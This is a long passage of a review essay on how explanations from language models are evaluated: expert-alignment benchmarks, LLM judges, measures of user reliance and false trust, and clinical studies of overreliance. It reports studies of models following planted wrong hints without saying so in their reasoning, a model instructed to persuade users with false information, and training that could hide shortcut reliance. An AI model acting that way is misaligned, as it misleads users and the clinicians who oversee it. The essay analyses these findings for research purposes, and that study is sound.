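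Anchoring could have affected the validation of the scoring stages as well. The annotators were machine-learning PhD students among the paper's own authors, whom the experts had trained. They checked the evaluator's output on 35 explanations, five per task, instead of doing the work themselves first:

| What they checked | Accuracy | Cohen's κ between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 0.943 | 0.717 |
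| Filtering and grouping | 0.871 | 0.402 |
| Alignment labels | 0.923 | 0.405 |

The last row resembles the example of the two doctors. Because the annotators approved most of the labels, a moderate κ is compatible with frequent agreement, but it is only limited evidence that they could identify the bad ones. The experts themselves discussed 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the labels, though agreement in medicine required further changes to the evaluator's instructions.

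### CGBench: reasons that experts wrote for their own work

Experts in some professions already write down their reasons. ClinGen is a US resource whose experts read research papers to decide whether a gene or genetic variant causes a disease, and record why each piece of evidence counts. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) turned these records into a benchmark with 2,680 expert explanations. The experts weren't writing about a language model's output, so it can't have influenced their explanations.

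In one task, a model reads a paper and assigns a code for the kind and strength of its evidence. A second language model, the judge, then compares the model's explanation with the curator's and decides whether they refer to the same evidence and draw the same conclusion. These are the agreement rates for cases where the model had assigned the right code:

| Model | No examples in the prompt (%) | 30 examples (%) |
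|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 70.4 |
| Llama 4 | 53.4 | 56.4 |
| o4-mini | 65.7 | 68.3 |

Even when GPT-4o had the right code, its explanation failed to match the curator's about half the time if it had no examples. Queen and colleagues caution that a model may have found a valid reading of the evidence that the curator didn't record. They also suggest that the examples may have helped GPT-4o imitate the curators' style, which could make the judge see its explanations as more similar to theirs even if the content was no better. To separate the effect of style from that of content, researchers could rewrite all the explanations in one style before judging them.

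### Language models as substitutes for experts

T-FIX and CGBench both depend on an LLM judge, so the judge needs validating too. Queen and colleagues compared three versions of the CGBench judge with a small set of explanations that they had matched by hand, with help from a medical trainee. The judge had an F1 of 0.615 without any context. Giving it the gene or variant and the disease raised this to 0.744, while adding the paper gave 0.723. They used the version with the highest score. An F1 of 0.744 still leaves many errors, and it is probably a little optimistic, because they used the same set to choose the judge and to measure it. A difference of two or three points between models, such as the one between o4-mini and GPT-4o with 30 examples, therefore means little.

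An LLM judge can appear well calibrated because the test was easy. Jang and colleagues first had the judges use the clinicians' rating scale, but their scores hardly distinguished the methods. They then switched to a scoring tool designed for medical students' admission notes and averaged nine scores, three from each of three models. With this approach, the judges' preferences matched the clinicians' in all 30 cases for consistency and helpfulness, and in 28 for correctness.

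But this comparison was only between TRIAGE and the integrated-gradients text, which the clinicians had rated far below everything else. In a larger sample of 1,000 patients, the judges chose TRIAGE every time, so a rule that always chose TRIAGE would have matched the clinicians about as well. The judges weren't tested against the clinicians on harder comparisons, such as TRIAGE against GPT-5.1, where the clinicians' ratings were close. GPT-5.1 was also one of the judges and had written the explanations that TRIAGE learned from for this dataset, so it may have favoured a style similar to its own.

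Two raters can also reach the same totals while disagreeing on individual cases. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge and four clinicians compare two kinds of explanation for 50 predictions by hospital risk models. The judge and the majority of the clinicians favoured the same method overall on reasoning and usefulness. The judge chose it for its reasoning in 33 of the 50 cases. If the clinicians had also chosen it in 33 cases, those could have included all 17 where the judge did not, leaving agreement on only 16. Researchers who want to replace experts with a judge should report agreement case by case.

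The experts' comments on T-FIX give a better idea of where judges go wrong. GPT-5-mini was reliable when the wording of a claim gave the answer away, as when a speaker says "thank you". It did worse when the answer depended on context:

- It gave full marks to the claim that "we" conveyed solidarity, although the speaker meant an institution.
- It fully accepted fading at all wavelengths as evidence for a Type Ia supernova, although other short-lived objects fade in the same way.
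- It scored vital signs separately when the doctors would have considered them together.

The choice of judge can also change a ranking. For the images of gallbladder surgery, GPT-5.2's explanations ranked last among the six models with GPT-5-mini as the judge (0.54), second with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.68) and first with Qwen2.5-VL (0.69). The first two judges ranked GPT-5-mini's explanations first. Havaldar and colleagues nevertheless consider the rankings largely consistent across judges, and all three judges did put the two Claude models last on the cosmology maps.

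Even if three judges agreed on every explanation, that would show only that the scores were reproducible, not that the explanations were faithful, because all three read the same text and none observed how the predictor computed its answer. In Jang and colleagues' results, for example, the integrated-gradients text scored 3.96 out of 10 with the judges, and the score rose to 6.68 when GPT-5.1 turned the same attributions into a medical interpretation. GPT-5.1 had added medical knowledge and better prose, but no new evidence about why the predictor had reached its answer.

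### A good reason may not be the model's reason

Experts, like LLM judges, can't tell from an explanation's text whether it describes what the model relied on. A T-FIX score depends only on the input, the answer, the explanation and the list of criteria. Two triage models that give the same answer and explanation for the same input therefore get the same score, even if one relies on blood pressure and the other on "Sepsis screen sent". This would still be true with better experts, more experts or perfect agreement between them.

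Some studies nevertheless ask experts to judge faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Yeo and colleagues asked clinicians to compare explanations on three qualities, including faithfulness, and the result for faithfulness was close to a tie. They acknowledge that the language model that writes up their explanations has enough medical knowledge to produce a fluent account from any source, so a high rating doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful to the predictor. When they removed the medical labels that another language model had given to the predictor's internal features, their method no longer clearly beat ordinary attribution scores.

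Jang and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, which is the better design. For 1,000 patients, they deleted the measurements that TRIAGE had cited for its predicted outcome and reran the model. This changed the predictions far more than deleting the same number of measurements at random, which is evidence that the model depends on what it cites. But the cited measurements are probably the most abnormal ones, which would matter to almost any predictor. A stricter control would delete the measurements that a different model cited for the same prediction.

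Supporters of expert alignment can reply that faithfulness was never its purpose. Havaldar and colleagues argue that professionals need reasoning they can check against the principles of their field. A nurse who reads "temperature 38.9, blood pressure 92/54" can look at the patient's chart and decide whether these findings justify an urgent rating, whatever happened inside the model. The explanation then serves as an argument for the answer, as a corroborative citation does. This is a reasonable goal, as long as nobody presents the score as evidence of how the model works. T-FIX's opening question, whether a language model "thinks like an expert", encourages that mistake.

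Expert judgement becomes more informative when researchers combine it with an intervention. In the triage example, they could ask a doctor whether the cited reason is a good one and also change that part of the note to see whether the answer changes:

| | Changing the cited finding changes the answer | Changing it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor accepts the reason | The model seems to use a sound reason, though it may also use others | The explanation may be a convincing story, or another finding may be enough to produce the same answer |
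| The doctor rejects the reason | The model may rely on a shortcut, or on a real pattern that the doctor doesn't know | The explanation is probably wrong about both the medicine and the model |

The lower left cell is often the most valuable. "Sepsis screen sent" would fall there, and the hospital would learn from it that the model is partly copying a decision staff have already made. If the screen hasn't been ordered yet, the model may miss the patient. An unfamiliar reason could also be right, so the hospital should check it against patients' outcomes before dismissing it.

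Havaldar and colleagues suggest that future work might tune models to write explanations that align better with expert judgement, but this training could hide a model's reliance on shortcuts. A triage model could learn to cite the vital signs every time while still relying on the sepsis screen. Its alignment score would rise, but doctors would no longer see the odd explanations that might have alerted them to the shortcut.

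## Measuring whether explanations lead people to trust correct answers

A doctor can judge whether an explanation's reasons are good, but a hospital also needs to know how the explanation affects nurses' decisions. A useful explanation would lead nurses to accept the triage model's correct ratings and override its wrong ones. To test this, researchers need cases where they know whether the model's rating is correct but the participants don't.

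### Stated trust and reliance

Stated trust is the trust people report, for example by rating their agreement with "I trust this assistant" from 1 to 5. Reliance is acting on a model's output, such as by adopting its answer or leaving its text unedited. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones.

Stated trust can change while reliance stays the same. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers questioned a language model about scientific papers and then edited text it had written. One interface gave ordinary source citations, while the other, PaperTrail, matched each claim in an answer to evidence in the papers and marked claims that had none. Participants reported significantly less trust after using PaperTrail, but they didn't edit the model's text any more heavily. Someone looking only at the trust ratings would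 have concluded that the tool made people more careful. The amount of editing doesn't show whether reliance was appropriate either, because people may have corrected the wrong passages.

### Three ways to count mistakes

If participants accept or reject each answer, researchers can calculate:

acceptance of correct answers = correct answers accepted / all correct answers

acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

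false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Suppose nurses see 100 correct and 100 wrong triage ratings, with and without explanations:

| | Correct ratings accepted | Wrong ratings accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 50 | 50 / 110 = 45% |
| With explanations | 80 | 60 | 60 / 140 = 43% |

False trust falls even though the nurses accept ten more wrong ratings, because the number of correct ratings they accept grows by a third and the number of wrong ones by only a fifth. The same happens whenever acceptance of correct answers grows by a larger factor than acceptance of wrong ones.

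False trust also depends on how often the model is right. If the nurses saw 900 correct and 100 wrong ratings and accepted the same proportion of each with explanations, false trust would be 60 / 780, or 8 per cent. It therefore makes sense to compare this measure between studies only if the models were equally accurate.

The difference between how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones shows how well they tell the two apart. It is 0 for someone who accepts everything and about 0 for someone who guesses. In the example it rises from 10 to 20 points, so the explanations improve the nurses' judgement, but they also make the nurses more willing to accept any rating, right or wrong. Whether the explanations help overall depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm a wrong rating does.

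### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found a real case of this pattern in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer appeared alone or with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

| Shown with the answer | Correct accepted (%) | Wrong accepted (%) | Difference (points) | False trust (%) |
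|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 | 53.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 | 51.4 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 3.0 | 49.0 |

The last two columns are calculated from the other figures. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so people who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than correct ones. The changes between rows are therefore more informative than the values in any single row.

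Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, yet false trust fell. Sources raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction.

Whether adding an explanation to the sources helps people judge answers depends on the model's accuracy. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants were right slightly more often with sources alone (52.6 per cent) than with sources and an explanation (51.5 per cent). If nine in ten answers had been correct, and people had accepted the same proportions of correct and wrong answers as before, they would have been right more often with the explanation (74.2 per cent) than without it (69.2 per cent). But people might behave differently with a more accurate model.

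Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of this gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open links. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas invented or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look well supported.

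Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave figures of 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants accepted 69.7 per cent of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may account for part of the difference.

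### How sure people are that an answer is right

Some studies ask people how likely an answer is to be correct instead of having them accept or reject it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, then estimated how likely the models' answers were to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities.

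They grouped the answers by confidence and computed

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose people are 90 per cent sure of 60 answers, of which 60 per cent are correct, and 60 per cent sure of another 40, of which 50 per cent are correct. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers in each group, which here is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. Measured this way, people's calibration error was much higher than the models'. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy.

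Participants also found it hard to tell which answers were right. Their confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. The models' confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them judge which answers were correct. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could easily be due to chance.

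When the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for doubtful answers, people's estimates improved on both measures. However, Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a system by selecting responses in which the wording happened to match, rather than running a new experiment with one. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions also became no more accurate.

### Arguments for and against an answer

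In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four correct and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

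The study had five conditions, with 25 people in each. One group saw only DeepSeek-R1's answer. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation, which was either the model's chain of thought, a summary of that chain of thought, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations and the two-sided arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

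| Shown with the answer | Correct accepted (%) | Wrong accepted (%) | Difference (points) | False trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 | 47.3 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Chain of thought | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 43.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 40.9 |

Readers can check the acceptance of wrong answers even in a study that reports only accuracy and recall, which here means acceptance of correct answers. When half the answers are wrong,

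acceptance of wrong answers = 1 − 2 × accuracy + recall

The group that saw only the answer had a reported accuracy of 53.8 per cent and recall of 60.9 per cent, so the result is 1 − (2 × 0.538) + 0.609 = 0.533. The same calculation gives 58 per cent for one-sided explanations, 55 for chains of thought, 52 for summaries and 47 for arguments for and against. These are all within about a percentage point of the figures in the table.

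Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than their results support when they conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against it improve their judgement. By their measure, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, which they attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. Chains of thought raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. They helped people tell the two apart as well as the two-sided arguments did. Summaries also did better than the answer alone on both counts. Only one-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers.

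The sample is too small to settle any of this. The percentages correspond to 52 of 96 wrong answers accepted with the answer alone and 45 of 96 with arguments for and against. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the arguments runs from a 21-point reduction in acceptance to a 7-point increase. A correct interval would probably be wider, because each person made four judgements and these aren't independent. The paper reports no significance tests with these figures. Showing arguments for and against is promising but needs a larger trial, with about 185 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 7-point difference.

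Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5 per cent of the chains of thought, even though a different model wrote the one-sided explanations after the AI had answered. People accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6 per cent when they didn't. However, they judged only 55.8 per cent of the answers correctly when they found it helpful, compared with 66.7 per cent when they didn't. Ratings of helpfulness are therefore a poor substitute for measuring which answers people accept.

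### Explanations that improved decisions

Explanations helped much more in one experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students, 20 per condition, ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the questions correctly and four wrongly.

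| Shown with the model's answer | Right when the model was right (%) | Right when the model was wrong (%) | Right overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Probability of each option | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

With the model's explanations, students did better than the model's own 60 per cent, which means that they corrected more of its mistakes than they introduced. They still failed to correct more than half of them. (The middle column isn't the exact opposite of accepting wrong answers, because a student can reject the model's answer and choose another wrong one.)

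The result was probably better partly because the explanations covered every option. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each, including those it rejected, so students could compare them, much as people can with arguments for and against an answer. An LSAT logic question also contains all the information needed to answer it, so a student can check an explanation against the passage. By contrast, one of the questions Kim and colleagues asked was whether lungs or skin contain more water, which most people can't work out from an explanation.

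Another experiment in the same paper used visual puzzles with a missing panel, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prompted to justify only the option it preferred. Students who read these explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the answer, and they corrected 16.2 per cent of the model's mistakes, the lowest rate of any condition, although the differences could be due to chance. In a related experiment with 27 students, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. When an explanation or a heat map was added, accuracy was 48.8 per cent, while average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

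These results fit the idea that explanations work better when they cover every option, but the experiments also used different tasks and models. Cohen and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause. A direct test would give some students an explanation of every LSAT option and others an explanation of only the chosen one. The paper also prints identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting the model's mistakes, so at least one is probably wrong.

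### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that people learn over time whether to trust an assistant. Undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to give false information. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

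The table shows how often students adopted the model's answer after the fifth conversation:

| Question in the fifth conversation | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Model right so far (%) | Model wrong so far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95 | 61 |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90 | 89 |
| One the student had confidently answered correctly | Yes | 67 | 21 |
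| One the student had confidently answered correctly | No | 38 | 48 |

Students who learned the right answers relied less on the model that had been wrong, while the others followed both models about equally often (the difference between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance). Students in the second row did report that the model with the worse record had said more incorrect things (4.0 against 3.0 on a 7-point scale), but this didn't change how often they followed it.

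The arguments themselves made a large difference. In the experiment with confident, correct answers, Jones and colleagues gave some students only a bare statement of the model's answer instead of a conversation. The model's fifth answer in that experiment was always wrong, and students adopted it 17 per cent of the time after the bare statement and 42 per cent of the time after a conversation.

A model told to persuade is an extreme case, and an ordinary assistant is rarely wrong five times in a row. But the effect of feedback matters for designing other studies. An experiment that reveals the correct answer after every case could make an explanation tool look safer than it would be in a hospital, where a nurse may not learn for days, if at all, whether a triage rating was right.

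### Do people benefit from faithful explanations?

None of these experiments tested whether a faithful explanation leads to better decisions than an unfaithful one. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was, so the explanations did not describe how a model had chosen its answer. Palod and colleagues' chains of thought and one-sided explanations were produced in different ways, but they also differed in length and style, and nobody checked whether the chains of thought were faithful.

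Users may not make this distinction. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them took its responses, at least in part, as accounts of how it had reached its answers.

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, came closer to varying faithfulness. They asked 99 people to imagine being reporters choosing a headline with help from an AI assistant. Some responses included an ordinary explanation, and others included one the model wrote when told to explain its choice falsely. Trust didn't differ significantly when people rated the responses one at a time, but they ranked those with false explanations lower when comparing responses side by side. Users normally see one response at a time, so the ratings are closer to ordinary use.

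This is weak evidence about faithfulness. Sharma and colleagues assumed, without testing, that the ordinary explanations reflected the model's reasoning. A model told to explain falsely may also write something implausible, which could account for the lower rankings. Because a headline has no correct answer, the study could measure stated trust but not appropriate reliance.

A better experiment would use a model whose reasons researchers already know, such as a triage model trained to rely on the phrase "Sepsis screen sent". They could write two explanations of similar length and style, one citing the screen and the other citing the vital signs, and show each to a different group of nurses. Some notes should lead the model to a wrong rating, for example because staff ordered the screen as a routine precaution. The faithful explanation, which cites the screen, could help nurses catch these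 errors but could also make them reject correct ratings that rest on the same odd reason. Researchers could detect both effects by measuring separately how often nurses accept correct ratings and how often they accept wrong ones.

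## Explanations and the trust of professionals in medicine, law and finance

An emergency nurse might notice an error in a model's sepsis rating, or a bad reason for the rating, that a layperson would miss. Experiments with health professionals suggest that expertise gives some protection against wrong advice, but less than one might hope.

### Experienced readers and wrong suggestions

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

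| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still rated fewer than half of those images correctly. The gap between the columns reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The error rate of 30 per cent was far higher than in real screening, and no patient depended on the readings. The experiment varied the advice but not an explanation of it, so it can't show whether a good or bad explanation would have changed these figures.

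Training doesn't seem to remove the problem either. Sánchez reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked on six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. One group saw the original suggestions, and the other saw suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

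Physicians may be inclined to follow advice when they are unsure. In another experiment in the review, the same wrong advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

An AI's omissions can also mislead experts. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71 per cent without prompts to 39 per cent with them. Explaining each prompt wouldn't have helped readers find these cancers, because the AI had produced no prompts for them.

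Professionals also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez stresses that the trial didn't measure why physicians with access to GPT-4 scored so far below the model alone, so poor prompting and distrust of correct suggestions are both possible reasons.

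### A wrong diagnosis on the screen

To measure overreliance, researchers need to know how often physicians would have made the same mistake without the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes this comparison. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, chosen to be hard to diagnose. An assistant listened to every conversation and produced diagnoses with brief reasons, but it displayed them in only 140 consultations, chosen at random, and hid them in the other 120.

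Physicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75 per cent of consultations when they could see the assistant, and in 65 per cent when it was hidden from them. Their first diagnosis was correct in 56 per cent of consultations with the assistant visible and 51 per cent with it hidden, a difference that could be due to chance.

The table shows how often the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's main suggestion. The totals in the first row come from subtraction, on the assumption that every suggestion not counted as wrong was right.

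| Assistant's suggestion | Hidden from the physician | Shown to the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

The assistant cannot be blamed for all 29 errors in the last cell, because physicians made the same mistake in 40 per cent of cases without seeing its suggestion. This is probably in part because the assistant had heard the same incomplete history. The 17-point difference suggests overreliance, but not conclusively (P = 0.09).

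Showing the suggestion raised agreement by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. The gap in agreement between right and wrong suggestions barely changed, from 24 to 25 points, so the physicians became more willing to follow the assistant without becoming better at judging it. A rough calculation from the published totals suggests that seeing a wrong suggestion led some physicians away from a correct diagnosis. The physician's first diagnosis appears to have been right in 14 of the 47 consultations where a wrong suggestion was hidden, but in only 6 of the 51 where it was visible. This wasn't one of the trial's planned comparisons.

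Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant helped most on the hardest cases and lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter. But they defined easy cases as those that physicians without the assistant had diagnosed well, so a case could count as easy because those physicians were lucky. This would tend to make the assisted group look worse by comparison.

The physicians rated the assistant 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness. The paper's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. The assistant always displayed diagnoses and reasons together, so the trial can't show which of them the physicians found persuasive.

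### Adding an explanation to the advice

According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), earlier studies mostly measured whether a model's diagnoses were correct and neglected how its explanations influenced physicians. To measure that influence, researchers have to show physicians the same advice with and without an explanation.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so practice may account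 for some of the improvement. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the heat maps led them to reject correct predictions or accept wrong ones.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct. An explanation that only made people more likely to follow it would therefore also have raised accuracy.

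In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that explanations don't consistently reduce reliance on wrong advice and occasionally increase trust in it. They also note that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check. If so, an explanation should help most when it makes checking easier, for example by pointing a nurse to a reading she can look up.

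Another approach is to keep the advice the same and corrupt the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases with help from an AI. Without telling the clinicians, the researchers shuffled the scores showing how much each patient characteristic had contributed to the AI's dose. This isolates the effect of the explanation. But experts had checked the shuffled versions to make sure that none described a plausible patient. The test could therefore reveal whether nonsensical explanations sway clinicians, but not whether a medically sound reason that the model never used would mislead them.

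### Three intervention tests and a panel of physicians

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of faithfulness with ratings by professionals. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

In the first test, the model answered a question and listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a phrase copied from the question. The researchers blanked out one of these phrases at a time and asked again. In the second, they put three worked examples before the question, all with "B" as the correct option, to see whether the model would favour "B". In the third, they added a hint pointing to either the right option or a wrong one, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B".

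| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original question (%) | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Correct with a phrase blanked out, on average (%) | 90 | 78 | 84 |
| Blanked phrases that changed the answer (%) | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Chose "B" wrongly after the biased examples (%) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Followed a wrong hint (%) | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Mentioned the wrong hint (%) | 0 | 51 | 0 |

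Afolabi and colleagues take the low figures in the third row as evidence that the stated reasoning often doesn't drive the answer. But while Lanham and colleagues had edited the reasoning, Afolabi and colleagues edited the question. Their test shows whether the answer depends on a phrase in the question, not whether the model uses its stated reasoning.

The paper's example shows how such a test can miss a real reason. The question describes a baby with silver hair and "recurrent bacterial infections". Blanking out the quoted words leaves the next sentence, which states that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. The model can still use the infections to make the diagnosis, so an unchanged answer is little evidence of whether they mattered.

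The paper also claims that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them. For ChatGPT-5, a removal corrected 31 per cent of the wrong answers on average and spoiled 5 per cent of the right ones. But the model had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so about 2.5 answers improved and 4.6 got worse. Accuracy fell for all three models. (The text gives Claude's loss as 1 point and a table gives 8. The rates of damage and repair imply 7.5, so the table is probably right.)

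None of the explanations mentioned the position of the options, but this isn't evidence of unfaithfulness, because the biased examples had almost no effect on the answers.

The hints had a much stronger effect. Accuracy fell from 87–91 per cent without a hint to 13–26 per cent with a wrong one. Claude mentioned the wrong hint about half the time, but followed it 80 per cent of the time whether or not it mentioned it. A nurse who read these explanations would have learned of the influence in about half of Claude's cases and in none of the others. The keyword search for mentions excluded phrases such as "despite the hint", so it may have missed some. The hints were also flat statements of the supposedly correct answer, which is a cruder influence than most in a hospital.

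In the second part of the study, each of the three models answered 30 questions that patients had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians distinguished the models more clearly. Their average scores for medical accuracy ranged from 3.49 for Gemini to 4.03 for ChatGPT on a scale up to 5, whereas the laypeople's average scores for trustworthiness ranged only from 3.83 to 3.98.

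Afolabi and colleagues then correlated the two groups' ratings over each model's 30 answers:

| Laypeople's rating | Physicians' rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Logical consistency | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Trustworthiness | Medical accuracy | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Ease of understanding | Medical accuracy | −0.37 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Ease of understanding | Completeness | −0.38 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

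Laypeople trusted ChatGPT answers that physicians found logical, but their trust had almost no relation to medical accuracy. They also found the more accurate and complete answers harder to understand. This would be worrying if it held generally, since a patient might choose a clearer answer over a better one.

The evidence for such a pattern is weak. Of the study's 45 correlations, 8 were significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance would produce about two. None of the eight would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The raters also disagreed a good deal. The reliability of the average rating was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the laypeople, so even if the two groups' underlying opinions matched perfectly, the correlation between their average ratings would be only about √(0.49 × 0.50) = 0.49. A low correlation in the table may therefore reflect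 noisy ratings as much as real disagreement between the groups.

The physicians rated whether the answers were logical, accurate, complete, suitably urgent and potentially harmful. These are judgements about the quality of the text, although the paper's abstract refers to them as assessments of faithfulness. The prompt for the forum questions specified a concise reply without unnecessary detail and didn't include a request to explain the model's reasoning. None of the three intervention tests used these replies. The study therefore can't show whether physicians are better than laypeople at recognising an unfaithful explanation.

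### What clinicians like to read

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinicians in the United States, about four fifths of them nurses, to compare four kinds of explanation. The explanations concerned a BERT classifier that predicted from admission notes whether patients in intensive care would die in hospital:

- LIME coloured the words that counted for or against the prediction.
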